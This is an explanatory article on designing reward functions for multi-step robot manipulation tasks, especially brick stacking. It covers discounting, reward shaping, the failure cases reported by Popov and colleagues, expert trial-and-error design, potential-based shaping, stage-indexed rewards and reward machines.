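# Automatic generation of reward functions for multi-step robot tasks

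## How a robot learns from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program called the reward function scores the result at each moment, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's behavior to increase the total score. In robotics, a person usually writes the reward function by hand. This is easy when the robot only has to move its gripper to a point in space, but much harder when it has to do several things in the right order, because a small mistake in the scoring can leave it stuck halfway. Automatic reward generation methods use software to write, tune or learn the reward function instead.

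### The brick-stacking task

Stacking one brick on another is about the simplest example of why multi-step tasks are difficult. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) set up this task in a physics simulator in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. Two Lego Duplo bricks lie on a table near a Jaco, a commercial robot arm with six joints in the arm and three in the fingers. The task has three stages, in which the arm must reach the first brick, grasp it, and stack it on the second. The stages depend on one another because a grip that is good enough to lift the brick may still make stacking impossible.

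The simulator advances in time steps of 50 milliseconds, and each attempt, or episode, lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. At every step the robot receives the state, a list of numbers that describes the situation: the angles and velocities of the nine joints, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distances from the bricks to the point where the fingertips would meet. It responds with an action, here nine numbers that set the velocity of each joint. The rule that turns a state into an action is called the policy, and it is now nearly always a neural network. The reward function then computes the reward, a single number. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the first brick sits on the second and 0 otherwise.

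### Return and discounting

Training does not try to make any single reward large. It tries to make the return large, and the return is the sum of all the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time step $t$, $T$ is the last time step, and $\gamma$ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number just below 1. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.99 and that the reward function pays 1 once, at the moment the stack is complete. Three different episodes then have these returns:

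- stack complete at step 50: $0.99^{50} \times 1 \approx 0.61$
- stack complete at step 100: $0.99^{100} \times 1 \approx 0.37$
- no stack: $0$

Discounting gives a policy that stacks sooner a higher return, even though the reward function has no term for speed. Even a small change in the discount factor can have a large effect. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.98 reduces the value of a reward of 1 for stacking at step 100 from 0.37 to 0.13. In a task with several stages, the reward for the last stage comes latest, so discounting reduces it the most.

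### How training changes the policy

The policy network starts with random parameters, so the arm moves aimlessly at first. Popov and colleagues trained their network with an extended version of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients. This algorithm runs the current policy with some random noise added to the actions, and stores the state, action, reward and next state from each time step in a memory. It then uses the memory to update two networks, the critic and the policy. The critic learns to predict the return that will follow from taking a given action in a given state. Its target is the reward at that time step plus $\gamma$ times its own prediction for the next one, so the value of a success spreads backwards, one time step at a time, to the actions that led to it. The algorithm also shifts the policy's parameters slightly toward actions that the critic rates higher. After many thousands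 of rounds, if all goes well, the arm learns the skill. Other algorithms work differently, but all of them need some actions to receive more reward than others. If every reward in memory is 0, the critic learns to predict 0 everywhere, and the policy has no direction in which to improve.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A reward given only when the whole task is complete is called a sparse reward. It is easy to write and hard to misread. But the robot has to complete the task by accident before it can learn anything from the reward, and the chance of that shrinks with every stage. Suppose, for illustration, that random motion brings the fingers to the brick in one episode out of ten, that one in a thousand of those episodes leads to a firm grip, and that one grip in a thousand ends with the brick on top of the other. Then only one episode in ten million produces a reward, and at 7.5 seconds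 each, ten million episodes take more than two years of robot time.

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) state in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* that, as a general rule, finding a non-zero reward gets exponentially harder as the task gets longer and the action has more dimensions. They compared their method with Hindsight Experience Replay on the task of carrying a block to a point in the air. Hindsight Experience Replay makes some use of failures by relabeling them. If the block ended up in the wrong place, the algorithm stores the episode a second time as a successful attempt to put it there. It still failed every time. The bottleneck was gripping the block, which random actions almost never achieve, so there was hardly ever a lifted block to relabel. When the method's inventors had earlier started half of the episodes with the block already in the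 gripper, this became the easiest of their three tasks.

The brick results are consistent with this. Using the same kind of sparse reward and many network updates per time step, Popov and colleagues got their first successful grasping policies after about 2,000 episodes, and their first successful stacking policies after about 1,300 when the brick began in the hand. The sparse reward alone failed on the whole task, in which the robot had to pick the brick up from the table and stack it.

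Several methods have learned to stack blocks from a sparse reward, all with the help of knowledge from outside the reward. Nair and colleagues stacked several blocks using 100 human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019) describes two earlier methods that stacked two blocks without demonstrations. One picked practice tasks from a small collection, favoring those on which learning progress was changing most. The other gathered experience with additional policies that pursued simpler, predefined aims. Popov and colleagues also succeeded with a sparse reward once they started episodes from points along the path of a controller that could already do the task.

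The more common remedy is to put the knowledge into the reward itself. A dense reward varies from time step to time step and so guides learning before the task is complete. For the brick task, it might give a little more reward the closer the fingers are to the brick, a bonus while the brick is off the table, and the full amount for the stack. Each component is a reward term, and the number that multiplies it is its weight. Adding dense terms to a sparse reward is called reward shaping. Shaping gives the policy useful feedback from its first clumsy movements, but it also rewards behavior that nobody wanted for its own sake, and training reinforces that behavior as readily as it reinforces completing the task.

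### The success test is not the reward

Once the reward contains such extras, a high return no longer proves that the robot did the job, and somebody has to check separately. The measure of whether the whole task was done is the success test. (Some papers call it the fitness function or the true task metric.)

Simulators usually include a test for success. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, the robot has 50 time steps to put a red cube on a green one and let go without the red cube falling. The robot succeeds only if the red cube is on top of the green one (to within half a cube's size), is not moving, and is not in the robot's grip. The last two conditions rule out near misses, such as an arm that holds the cube in the right place forever. RoboVerse's *stack_cube* has the same three conditions and lists both a dense and a sparse reward for the task,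 so two different training signals share one definition of success. For a harder task with three cubes, ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_pyramid* supports only a sparse reward or none.

The success test also differs from a list of stages. *Stack Two Cubes*, another simulated task, has three stages: the robot holds one cube, then holds both, then completes the stack. The success test requires only that the lower cube rest on the table and the upper cube rest on the lower one, without both touching the table at once, so a robot that reached this arrangement without following the stages would pass.

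### The reward design problem

If reward and success test are separate things, a natural question is which reward function leads to the best score on the test. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, posed it as a search problem. They were thinking about evolution, in which an animal's pleasures and pains play the part of rewards and reproductive success plays the part of the test, but the definition applies to robots without change. A follow-up, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gives it as a formula:

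$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle} \big[ F(h) \big]$$

The learner $A$ trains in an environment $E$, using a candidate reward function $r$ from a set $R$ of possible ones. The environment is drawn from a distribution $P$, such as tables with the bricks in random positions. A history $h$ records everything that happens, and the success test $F$ converts that history into a score. The best reward function, $r^*$, has the highest average score over many environments and runs. In robotics, $F$ usually scores only the trained policy, not the attempts made during training.

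Automatic reward generation involves two searches, one inside the other. The inner search is ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that earns a high return under a fixed reward. The outer search looks for the reward, and it uses neither the return nor the discount factor. The discount factor is a parameter of the learner and plays no part in $F$.

It may seem obvious that the best reward is simply the success test itself, paid out as the robot goes along. Singh and colleagues showed with a small experiment that it often is not. Their learner lived on a grid of 6 by 6 squares, with food in one corner and water in another, and scored one point for every time step on which it was not hungry. A meal kept hunger away for a single time step. Water scored nothing, but a thirsty learner could not eat, and thirst came back with a probability of 0.1 per time step after a drink.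 They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a fixed reward to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let learners live with them for 75,000 time steps. The best one looked like this:

| Situation | Points on the success test | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

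The success test gives the two hungry rows the same value, while the best reward function subtracts an extra 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst had some penalty of this kind, because it steered the learner toward water before the learner had worked out that water leads to food. Performance peaked sharply at a penalty of around 0.04, and some reward functions made being free of thirst so attractive that the learner kept drinking and ate too little. A brick-stacking reward that gives credit for grasping has the same structure, because grasping, like drinking, earns nothing on the success test but is necessary for everything that does.

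In practice, people mostly do the outer search by hand. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, writing one, training with it, looking at the result and changing it before training again. Each round requires a full training run. The resulting reward may also not suit a different learner, since the formula defines the best reward for a particular learner $A$. On a version of the food-and-water grid, Booth and colleagues ranked reward functions by how well the resulting policies did on the true task, and rankings made with different discount factors, learning rates or algorithms were largely uncorrelated. These problems are a good reason to automate the outer search. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same definition,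 with program code as the set of possible rewards.

### Simulator state and camera images

A reward function can only use quantities that can be measured. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so one line of code can check whether the brick is at least 3 centimeters above the table, which Popov and colleagues used as their sign of a grasp. With a physical robot, however, they point out that finding the bricks' positions may take extra instrumentation.

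One way around this is to train in simulation, where the exact state is available. Only training needs the reward, so the finished policy can run on a real robot without the exact state, as long as the policy's own inputs are available. The alternative is to compute the reward from camera images. Nobody can write a short formula that goes from pixels to "the brick is in the gripper", so this requires a reward model, a network trained to output a reward or an estimate of progress from images. A reward computed from exact state can encourage the wrong behavior, but its measurements are correct, whereas a reward model can also misread the images, for instance when the fingers hide the brick from the camera.

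Two kinds of general-purpose network do much of this work. One is the language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can write text, including program code. Ma and colleagues, for example, used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions computed from the simulator's state.

A vision-language model is trained on images and text together, so it can relate a picture to words. Given a camera frame and the phrase "the red brick is on top of the blue brick", it can estimate how well the two match.

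## Why hand-set weights fail to keep the steps in order

When a simulator supplies exact positions, a dense reward for stacking one brick on another takes only a few lines of code. A typical version adds up four terms at every time step:

$$r_t = w_1 \cdot \text{near}_t + w_2 \cdot \text{lifted}_t + w_3 \cdot \text{aligned}_t + w_4 \cdot \text{stacked}_t$$

- *near* rises from 0 to 1 as the fingers approach the first brick, which draws the arm toward it.
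- *lifted* is 1 while the brick is well above the table and 0 otherwise, which encourages a grip.
- *aligned* rises from 0 to 1 as the lifted brick approaches its place on the second brick, which guides the carrying.
- *stacked* is 1 while the first brick sits on the second. This is the only term that matters to the success test.

The formula scores each moment separately and doesn't specify an order, so a designer who wants the robot to reach, then lift, then stack can only make the later stages worth more and hope that the order follows. The robot will learn the order if moving on always brings a higher return than staying at the current stage. But that also depends on how long the next stage takes, how often it fails, the discount factor, and whether success ends the episode, none of which appear in the formula.

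### Four rewards for one task

Popov and colleagues tried out this kind of reward on the brick task in 2017. The experiments are old by the standards of the field, but they compare four versions of one reward on one task, so it is easy to see what each term contributed. The components had these values:

| Situation | Reward per time step |
|---|---|
| Fingertips inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
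| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| First brick stacked on the second | 1.00 |
| Fingers approaching the first brick | rises smoothly from 0 to 0.125 |
| Lifted brick approaching its place on the second | rises smoothly from 0.25 to 0.5 |

The numbers appear to be totals, judging by the ranges in the last two rows. The reward for lifting the brick is therefore 0.25, including the 0.125 for being near it. In the formula above, the weights would be 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, if the earlier terms still count once the later ones begin.

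For each version, they trained ten networks with different random starting parameters. When both bricks began on the table, the results were as follows:

| Components in the reward | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| Stacked only | Nothing |
| Lifted, stacked | To grasp, but very slowly |
| Near, lifted, stacked | To grasp much sooner, but nothing further |
| All of these plus the smooth terms | The whole task |

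In every version that rewarded lifting, a finished stack earned four times as much as a lifted brick, but the larger reward was not enough on its own. In the versions without smooth terms, every movement between lifting and stacking earns the same 0.25, so the policy gets no signal about where to take the brick. The smooth carrying term makes the reward rise as the brick gets closer to where it should go.

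The starting positions also mattered. When some episodes began with the brick already in the gripper, the reward for lifting and stacking alone produced some policies that could do the whole task, with the same weights that had failed before.

With the full reward, learning from scratch took fewer than 10 million time steps, which would have taken less than 10 hours on 16 real robots. In a final test from 1,000 random starting positions, the trained policies stacked the brick 95.5% of the time. The success rate was 99.2% for grasping alone and 98.2% for stacking a brick already in the hand. The paper does not specify which reward produced the 95.5% policy.

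### Three failures

Popov and colleagues also report three failures that surprised them while they were designing the components.

In one case, the arm learned a grip that lifted the brick but made stacking impossible. The lifting term depends only on the brick's height, so a grip with a finger wrapped under the brick, for example, earns the same 0.25 as a clean grip from above. Training tends to settle on whichever grip the arm finds first. To change it, the arm would have to put the brick down, go without the 0.25 for a while, and pick the brick up again for the same reward. A better grip earns more only through the stacking reward, so until the arm has stacked a brick at least once, the critic has no data that distinguishes a good grip from a useless one.

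In another case, the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. The code measured the brick's position at the wrong reference point. If that point is near one end of the brick, tipping the brick onto its other end raises the point without lifting the brick. Tipping is also much easier than gripping. Changing the weights cannot fix this, because a larger weight on lifting would also increase the reward for flipping.

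In the third case, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Popov and colleagues do not explain this gap, but one possible cause is the height threshold. A Duplo brick is about 2 centimeters tall, so lowering one brick onto another may take it below the 3-centimeter threshold before the two have joined. For those few time steps, the arm would receive less reward than it did by holding the brick still.

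### The price of letting go

It may seem odd that a short gap could outweigh a reward four times as large. To see how it can, suppose that holding the lifted brick earns 0.25 per time step and a finished stack earns 1 per time step, as in the table, and that the discount factor is 0.99. (The paper gives no value, so this is an assumption.) Suppose also that an attempt to stack takes 10 time steps without any reward, that it succeeds with probability $p$, and that the arm earns nothing after a failure. If the episode is long enough for its end not to matter, the two options have these returns:

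$$V_{\text{hold}} = \frac{0.25}{1 - 0.99} = 25 \qquad\qquad V_{\text{try}} = p \times \frac{0.99^{10} \times 1}{1 - 0.99} \approx 90.4\,p$$

Trying gives a higher expected return only if $p$ is above about 28%. An arm that has just learned to lift the brick will succeed much less often than that. Its attempts therefore lower its return, so training makes them rarer, and the arm gets less of the practice that would have raised $p$.

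This reward ranks the finished skills correctly, since reliable stacking is worth 90.4 and holding is worth 25. But it fails early in training, when the policy is still unskilled. A designer who checks the reward only by comparing a perfect stack with a held brick will miss this problem.

The threshold is also sensitive to details that seem to have little to do with the weights:

| Variation | Value of holding | Value of an attempt that always succeeds | Success rate needed |
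|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 25 | 90.4 | 28% |
| The arm holds the brick right at its place and earns 0.5 per step | 50 | 90.4 | 55% |
| Only 20 time steps remain in the episode | 4.6 | 8.6 | 53% |
| After a failure, the arm is holding the brick again 20 steps later | 25 | 90.4 | 9% |
| A stack earns 10 per step | 25 | 904 | 3% |
| A stack earns 1 once and ends the episode | 25 | 0.9 | Impossible |

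The smooth carrying term in the second row made the whole task learnable, but it also doubles the value of hovering over the second brick and never letting go. Popov and colleagues' arm learned to stack with this term anyway, so its actual conditions must have been more forgiving than those assumed here. One likely reason, covered in the fourth row, is that an arm that drops a brick can usually pick it up again.

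The last row is the worst case. After four time steps of holding, the arm has already earned more than a perfect attempt would bring, so even an expert policy would unlearn stacking if training continued under such a reward. This case is easy to create by accident because ending the episode on success is a natural choice, and a reward of 1 for success looks large next to 0.25.

### Why not just raise the last weight?

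Making the final reward so large that even a clumsy attempt is worthwhile would in principle fix the problem in the fifth row, but the right size is hard to choose because it depends on the arm's success rate and the discount factor. If success ends the episode, a one-time reward has to exceed about 28 to beat holding for an arm that always succeeds, and about 276 for an arm that succeeds one time in ten. With a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, holding is worth 250, so even an arm that always succeeds needs a reward of more than 250.

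Very large rewards may also make learning harder. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of hand-written rewards for the same simulated robot-arm tasks. In the older set, the reward for picking up and placing an object starts slightly below zero and peaks at around 1,200. In the newer set, it runs from 0 to 10. A single network trained on ten tasks at once with a method called PaCo reached a success rate of 26.2% with the older rewards and 73.6% with the newer ones. All the other multi-task methods they tested also did better with the newer set.

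They attribute the difference mainly to the critic, which predicts returns more accurately when rewards have a similar scale across tasks. But the two sets of rewards also differ in design, so scale may not explain the whole difference. The choice of rewards also made no significant difference to MAML, an algorithm for adapting quickly to new tasks, whose critic learns in another way. Still, a designer who multiplies the last weight by 100 to solve the holding problem may make returns harder for a critic to predict across tasks.

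Another option is to change what the dense terms reward. For example, potential-based shaping rewards changes in progress instead of the state itself, so holding still earns nothing extra.

### Repairs by hand

In practice, designers have mostly patched the reward for each task. Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, trained simulated arms at DeepMind, where Popov and colleagues had also worked, to stack objects with slanted or many-sided shapes. Their reward has five stages: grasp the object, lift it, hover over the other object, stack, and leave. Each stage has its own score between 0 and 1, and only the highest stage with a score above 0.1 counts. If $k$ stages lie below it and its score is $R$, the reward is

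$$r = \frac{k + R}{5}$$

The arm earns a reward of 0.8 per time step while it holds the object in the right position. To get the full 1.0, it has to move the gripper about 10 centimeters above the object, which it can do only by letting go.

This closes the gap because the reward stays at 0.8 while the fingers open, as long as the object stays where it is. By the same arithmetic, letting go is worthwhile only if it works more than 80% of the time, a higher threshold than 28%. But opening the fingers around an object already in place should be much easier than placing it from above, so the repair works by making the risky step safer rather than by making the final reward enormous.

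The reward depends on many hand-picked numbers. The reaching score fades out over 15 centimeters, the lifting score rises between heights of 5.5 and 10 centimeters, and the hovering target is 4 centimeters above the lower object, with a tolerance of 1 centimeter. Even the success test was hard to write. Lee and colleagues remark that everyone can recognize a stacked pair, but that defining one for many different shapes is surprisingly difficult.

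A task with a more complicated object needs more code. In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) reprint ManiSkill's hand-written reward for a mobile robot that has to open a cabinet door and leave it standing still. They count more than 100 lines of code, 10 candidate terms, and over 20 parameters to tune. The terms include the distance from the hand to the handle, the angle between the hand and a set of hand-designed grasps, and the speed and position of the door. ManiSkill's developers say the reward took them over a month. Mu and colleagues propose a method that learns a dense reward from trials instead, and for this task they had to write only two yes-or-no tests.

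Some of that month clearly went into the same problem as the held brick. Until the door reaches its target angle, the robot earns up to 1.5 per time step for moving it quickly. The door then has to stop, so this term disappears. The code replaces it with a constant 1.5, on top of a bonus of 2, to smooth the transition between stages, according to a comment in the code. Without the constant, a robot swinging the door at full speed would gain only 0.5 by reaching the target angle.

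The code also subtracts 7 from the reward at every time step. Even with every term at its largest possible value, the total is at most −1.5, so the reward is always negative. If success ends the episode, the robot therefore can't gain by lingering at an intermediate stage. But the offset also gives the robot a reason to fail quickly if failure can end the episode. Next to one of the terms, a programmer left a note wondering whether its lower bound is a problem.

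### How experts choose the numbers

Booth and colleagues, whose survey found that trial and error is the usual way to design rewards, also watched people design them this way for a task with almost no physics, unlike the tasks with grippers and bricks. They gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour with a small version of the food-and-water grid. The participants had to choose one reward for each combination of hunger and thirst, plus a learning algorithm and its settings, so that the learner would spend as much time as possible not hungry. Although all the available algorithms could learn the task from the success test alone, 97% of the participants added shaping.

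Most of the resulting rewards failed when food and water were in opposite corners. Only 14 of the 30 submitted rewards then had a best policy that did the task properly, compared with 25 when food and water were in neighboring corners. The longer walk exposed the same kind of flaw as the 10 unrewarded steps in the brick example, because on the way to the food the learner gave up reward that it could have received by staying at the water.

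The recordings of participants thinking aloud show how this happened. Of the 30, 83% ranked the four situations from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for being both. This participant considered thirst worse than hunger, and gave a learner that was hungry but not thirsty 0.3 per time step. Under that reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Training maximizes the total reward, so a ranking that seems sensible at each moment can still lead to the wrong behavior. Only about 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards add up over time. The brick-stacking values of 0.125, 0.25 and 1 also rank situations in this way.

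Trial and error did not reliably correct the mistakes, partly because each trial tested the reward together with one algorithm. The participants tried about four rewards each. Booth and colleagues took the 22 who had tried several and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts, and retested all their rewards with three standard algorithms. Of these 22 participants, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. With an algorithm called DDQN, one participant's discarded reward scored about 138,000 on the success test over the course of training, while the submitted reward scored 1,031.

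Booth and colleagues call this overfitting because the reward suits the setup in which the designer tested it, not the task in general. Their computer experiments show that the effect can be strong. They ranked 5,196 rewards with a simple learner at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For a smaller set of 107 rewards ranked with four algorithms, the highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25. One reward averaged about 232,000 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, and a large gap remained when they repeated the comparison with 30 new runs of each.

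These results all come from one toy task, and the correlations for robot arms could be higher. But the brick calculation gives a reason to expect some of the same effect in robot arms, because the discount factor and the learner's current success rate both affect whether a set of weights works.

More recent work suggests that reading a reward function is not much help either. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the same grid and asked them to choose the better one. The participants could also see a ranking of 12 recorded episodes from best to worst. In 65% of their choices, they picked the reward function that trained the better policy, and more than half of the participants did no better than chance.

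Their success rate rose to 93% when they also saw a score for each reward. The score measures how well the ranking of the episodes agrees with the returns that the reward gives them. Without ties, it is the number of pairs that the two put in the same order, minus the number that they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked, and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of 4, so this reward ranks it above staying parked, which most people would not. With four behaviors to compare, one of the six pairs is in the wrong order, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

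The score helps because it compares whole episodes, whereas people tend to compare single moments. For the brick task, it would reveal a reward that gives a higher return for holding the brick than for stacking it. It would not detect the beginner's problem if all the recorded attempts were successful, since the 28% threshold appears only when failures are included. Somebody also has to rank the episodes first, and the study did not count the time this takes.

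## Reward structures that enforce the order of steps

The arm holds its brick and never stacks it because it receives a reward for holding at every time step. Several reward structures prevent this, or at least encode the order of the stages explicitly instead of relying on the weights. People first wrote the stages, tests and numbers for these structures by hand. In many automatic methods, software now supplies one or more of them.

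### Paying for progress

Potential-based shaping rewards a change of situation instead of the situation itself. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a number for every state that should be higher the closer the state is to a finished task. At each step from one state to the next, the training program adds the change in potential to the ordinary reward:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

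Over a whole episode, nearly all of the added terms cancel. The potential of the state at step 5, for example, enters once with a plus sign when the robot arrives there and once with a minus sign when it moves on, both times multiplied by $\gamma^5$. Only the two ends are left:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The robot can't influence where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

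In the holding example, let the potential be 0.25 while the brick is in the hand and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. The arm starts with the brick in its hand:

| What the arm does | Added reward | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the brick forever | −0.0025 at every step | −0.25 |
| Drops it at once | −0.25 at the first step | −0.25 |
| Holds it for 10 steps, then stacks it | −0.0025 ten times, then −0.25 | −0.25 |

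The added reward is the same in all three cases, so only the true reward determines which choice is better. Attempting to stack is now better than holding the brick at any success rate above zero, whereas the old reward required 28%. An arm that starts with the brick on the table still receives about 0.25 when it lifts the brick, which gives it useful early feedback, but it gains nothing extra by continuing to hold it.

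Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy the best one unless the designer knows more about the environment. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) use loops to explain why. If a robot can return to where it started with a net gain in added reward, it may prefer going around in circles to finishing the task. Ignoring discounting, differences in potential add up to zero around a loop.

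The guarantee holds only if the formula uses the same discount factor as the training algorithm and all final states have the same potential, normally zero. These conditions are easy to get wrong in code, and a common mistake is to overlook the second when a time limit ends the episode. In episodes of 150 steps, like those of Popov and colleagues, an arm still holding the brick at the end would keep a discounted shaping reward of $0.99^{150} \times 0.25 \approx 0.055$ unless the program subtracts the potential at the last step.

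The theorem also concerns only which policy is best, and training may take very long to find that policy. The potential listed in the table doesn't indicate where to carry the brick, because it has the same value at every position between the tabletop and the second brick. A better potential would rise as the brick approaches its place. Such a term doubled the value of hovering there in the earlier weighted sum, but as a potential it adds nothing to that value.

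Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on several learning algorithms as using the potential to set their initial predictions of the return. The potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, and the robot has to unlearn a bad guess. The best guess is the return that an optimal policy would get from each state, although anyone who knew those returns would already have solved the task. With this potential, the remaining value of every state is zero, according to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*. The robot then doesn't have to look ahead, because each immediate reward shows, on average, whether an action was a mistake.

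### Paying by stage

A stage-indexed reward is simpler. It pays according to the number of stages completed, plus a bounded score for progress within the current one:

$$r = k + b(s), \qquad 0 \le b(s) < 1$$

Here $k$ is the number of completed stages. Because $b$ never reaches 1, every state in a later stage has a higher reward than any state in an earlier one. Lee and colleagues' five-stage reward for stacking has essentially this form, divided by 5. Mu and colleagues learn the progress score from trials and compare it with a simpler version in which the reward is just $k$. The form suits automation because errors in $b$ can't reverse the ranking of the stages, although errors in the tests that determine $k$ can.

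A correct ranking still doesn't settle whether a risky step is worth attempting. Suppose that an attempt at the next stage succeeds with probability $p$. A success adds 1 to the reward at every later time step. A failure sets the robot back by $d$ stages, and it needs $m$ time steps to return to where it was. Ignoring $b$, and assuming a long episode, the attempt raises the expected return only if

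$$\frac{p}{1-p} > d\,(1 - \gamma^m)$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the required success rates are:

| Stages lost by a failure | Robot recovers in 20 steps | Robot never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 67% |
| 3 | 35% | 75% |
| 4 | 42% | 80% |

The robot has more to lose at later stages, so the last stages of a long task need the most reliable attempts. As in the holding example, no success rate is high enough to justify an attempt if reaching the last stage ends the episode. Using the stage number as a potential would remove the success-rate threshold, because the robot would gain nothing by staying at a high stage.

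Another solution is to give each stage its own reward instead of adding the stages together. *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2023) turns the components of Lee and colleagues' reward into six separate tasks: open the gripper, reach and grasp, lift, place, stack, and stack and leave. Each task has its own policy and critic, but the tasks share most of the network. During an episode, a scheduler decides which policy controls the arm, and it learns to choose the sequence that does best on the last task. The stack-and-leave policy receives no reward for holding an object, so it gains nothing by keeping hold of one. It still benefits from the lifting policy, which lifts objects and so provides experience that random movements would almost never produce.

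The researchers trained on ten real Sawyer arms, with no simulator or demonstrations. After about 330,000 episodes, the arms stacked the objects and let go in only 26% of attempts. Training new networks on the recorded data raised this to 92%, and another 70,000 episodes and more training raised it to 96%. The best earlier method had reached 82%. At up to 20 seconds each, the 400,000 episodes took up to 2,200 hours of robot time. Most of the improvement came after the first phase, and the researchers attribute it to reusing all the data and to larger networks, so the 96% doesn't reflect the reward structure alone. The rewards relied on a system that tracked the objects' positions, although the policies worked from camera images.

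### Why some orders need memory

All of the rewards so far depend only on the current state. That is enough for plain stacking, where a brick in the gripper shows that the first stages are complete. But suppose the robot has to weigh the brick on a scale before stacking it. While the arm is carrying the brick, every position and velocity can be the same whether or not the brick has been weighed. A reward computed from the current state is then the same too, so the robot gets the full reward for stacking an unweighed brick. A bonus for touching the scale doesn't help, because the robot would get the same bonus on every visit.

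A reward machine adds the missing memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite-state machine, which means a fixed list of machine states with rules for moving between them. A machine for weighing and stacking could look like this:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The gripper lifts the brick | Lifted | 0 |
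| Lifted | The brick falls to the table | Start | 0 |
| Lifted | The brick rests on the scale | Weighed | 0 |
| Weighed | The brick rests on the second brick, with the gripper open | Done | 1 |

In all other cases, the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0. Stacking an unweighed brick gives no reward because the "Lifted" state has no rule for stacking.

Formally, a labeling function $L$ looks at what just happened in the environment and lists the events that are true. From the current machine state $u_t$ and this list, the machine determines its next state and the reward:

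$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u\big(u_t, L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big), \qquad r_t = \delta_r\big(u_t, L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big)$$

The policy also needs $u_t$ as an input. Otherwise it would have to choose the same action for a weighed and an unweighed brick. Once the policy has this input, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train it.

In the more general version, each machine state selects a reward function instead of a number, so dense terms for carrying can apply only while the robot should be carrying. Machines can also contain loops, choices and stages that can be completed in any order. But their memory is finite, so they can't count without limit, and a task such as "take out as many bricks as you put in" can't be expressed unless the designer sets a maximum number of bricks.

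In *RM-VLM* (2026), Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested how much the memory matters for rewards based on images. They showed a vision-language model the frames of successful episodes in random order and asked it how far along the task each frame was. The task was to visit a triangle and then a circle on a grid, and a visit left no visible trace. The correlation between the model's ranking and the true order was 0.54, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 when visited objects turned yellow, and to 0.99 when the program split each episode at the visit to the triangle and had the model judge the two parts separately.

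### Learning faster from a machine

A reward machine also makes training data more useful. Because the program has all the machine's rules, it can calculate what any movement would have earned in every other machine state. Suppose the robot places an unweighed brick on the second brick. It earns nothing, but the same movement would have earned 1 in the "Weighed" state, so the program stores that version too. The robot can therefore learn to stack before it has ever used the scale. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this extra data counterfactual experience.

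They tested the idea on a simulated running robot with six joints. It had to run back and forth between two locations as often as possible in 1,000 time steps, and received a reward of 1,000 for each lap. With counterfactual experience, it averaged 9 laps by the end of training. An ordinary algorithm that received the same machine state as input did no better than random after 30 million time steps, or more than three days of computing.

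A third method trained a separate policy for each transition and completed about 6 laps. Each policy tried to reach its point as quickly as possible, so the robot arrived at full speed and overshot before it could turn around. The robot trained with counterfactual experience learned to brake early. Optimizing each stage separately therefore does not always produce the best performance on the whole task.

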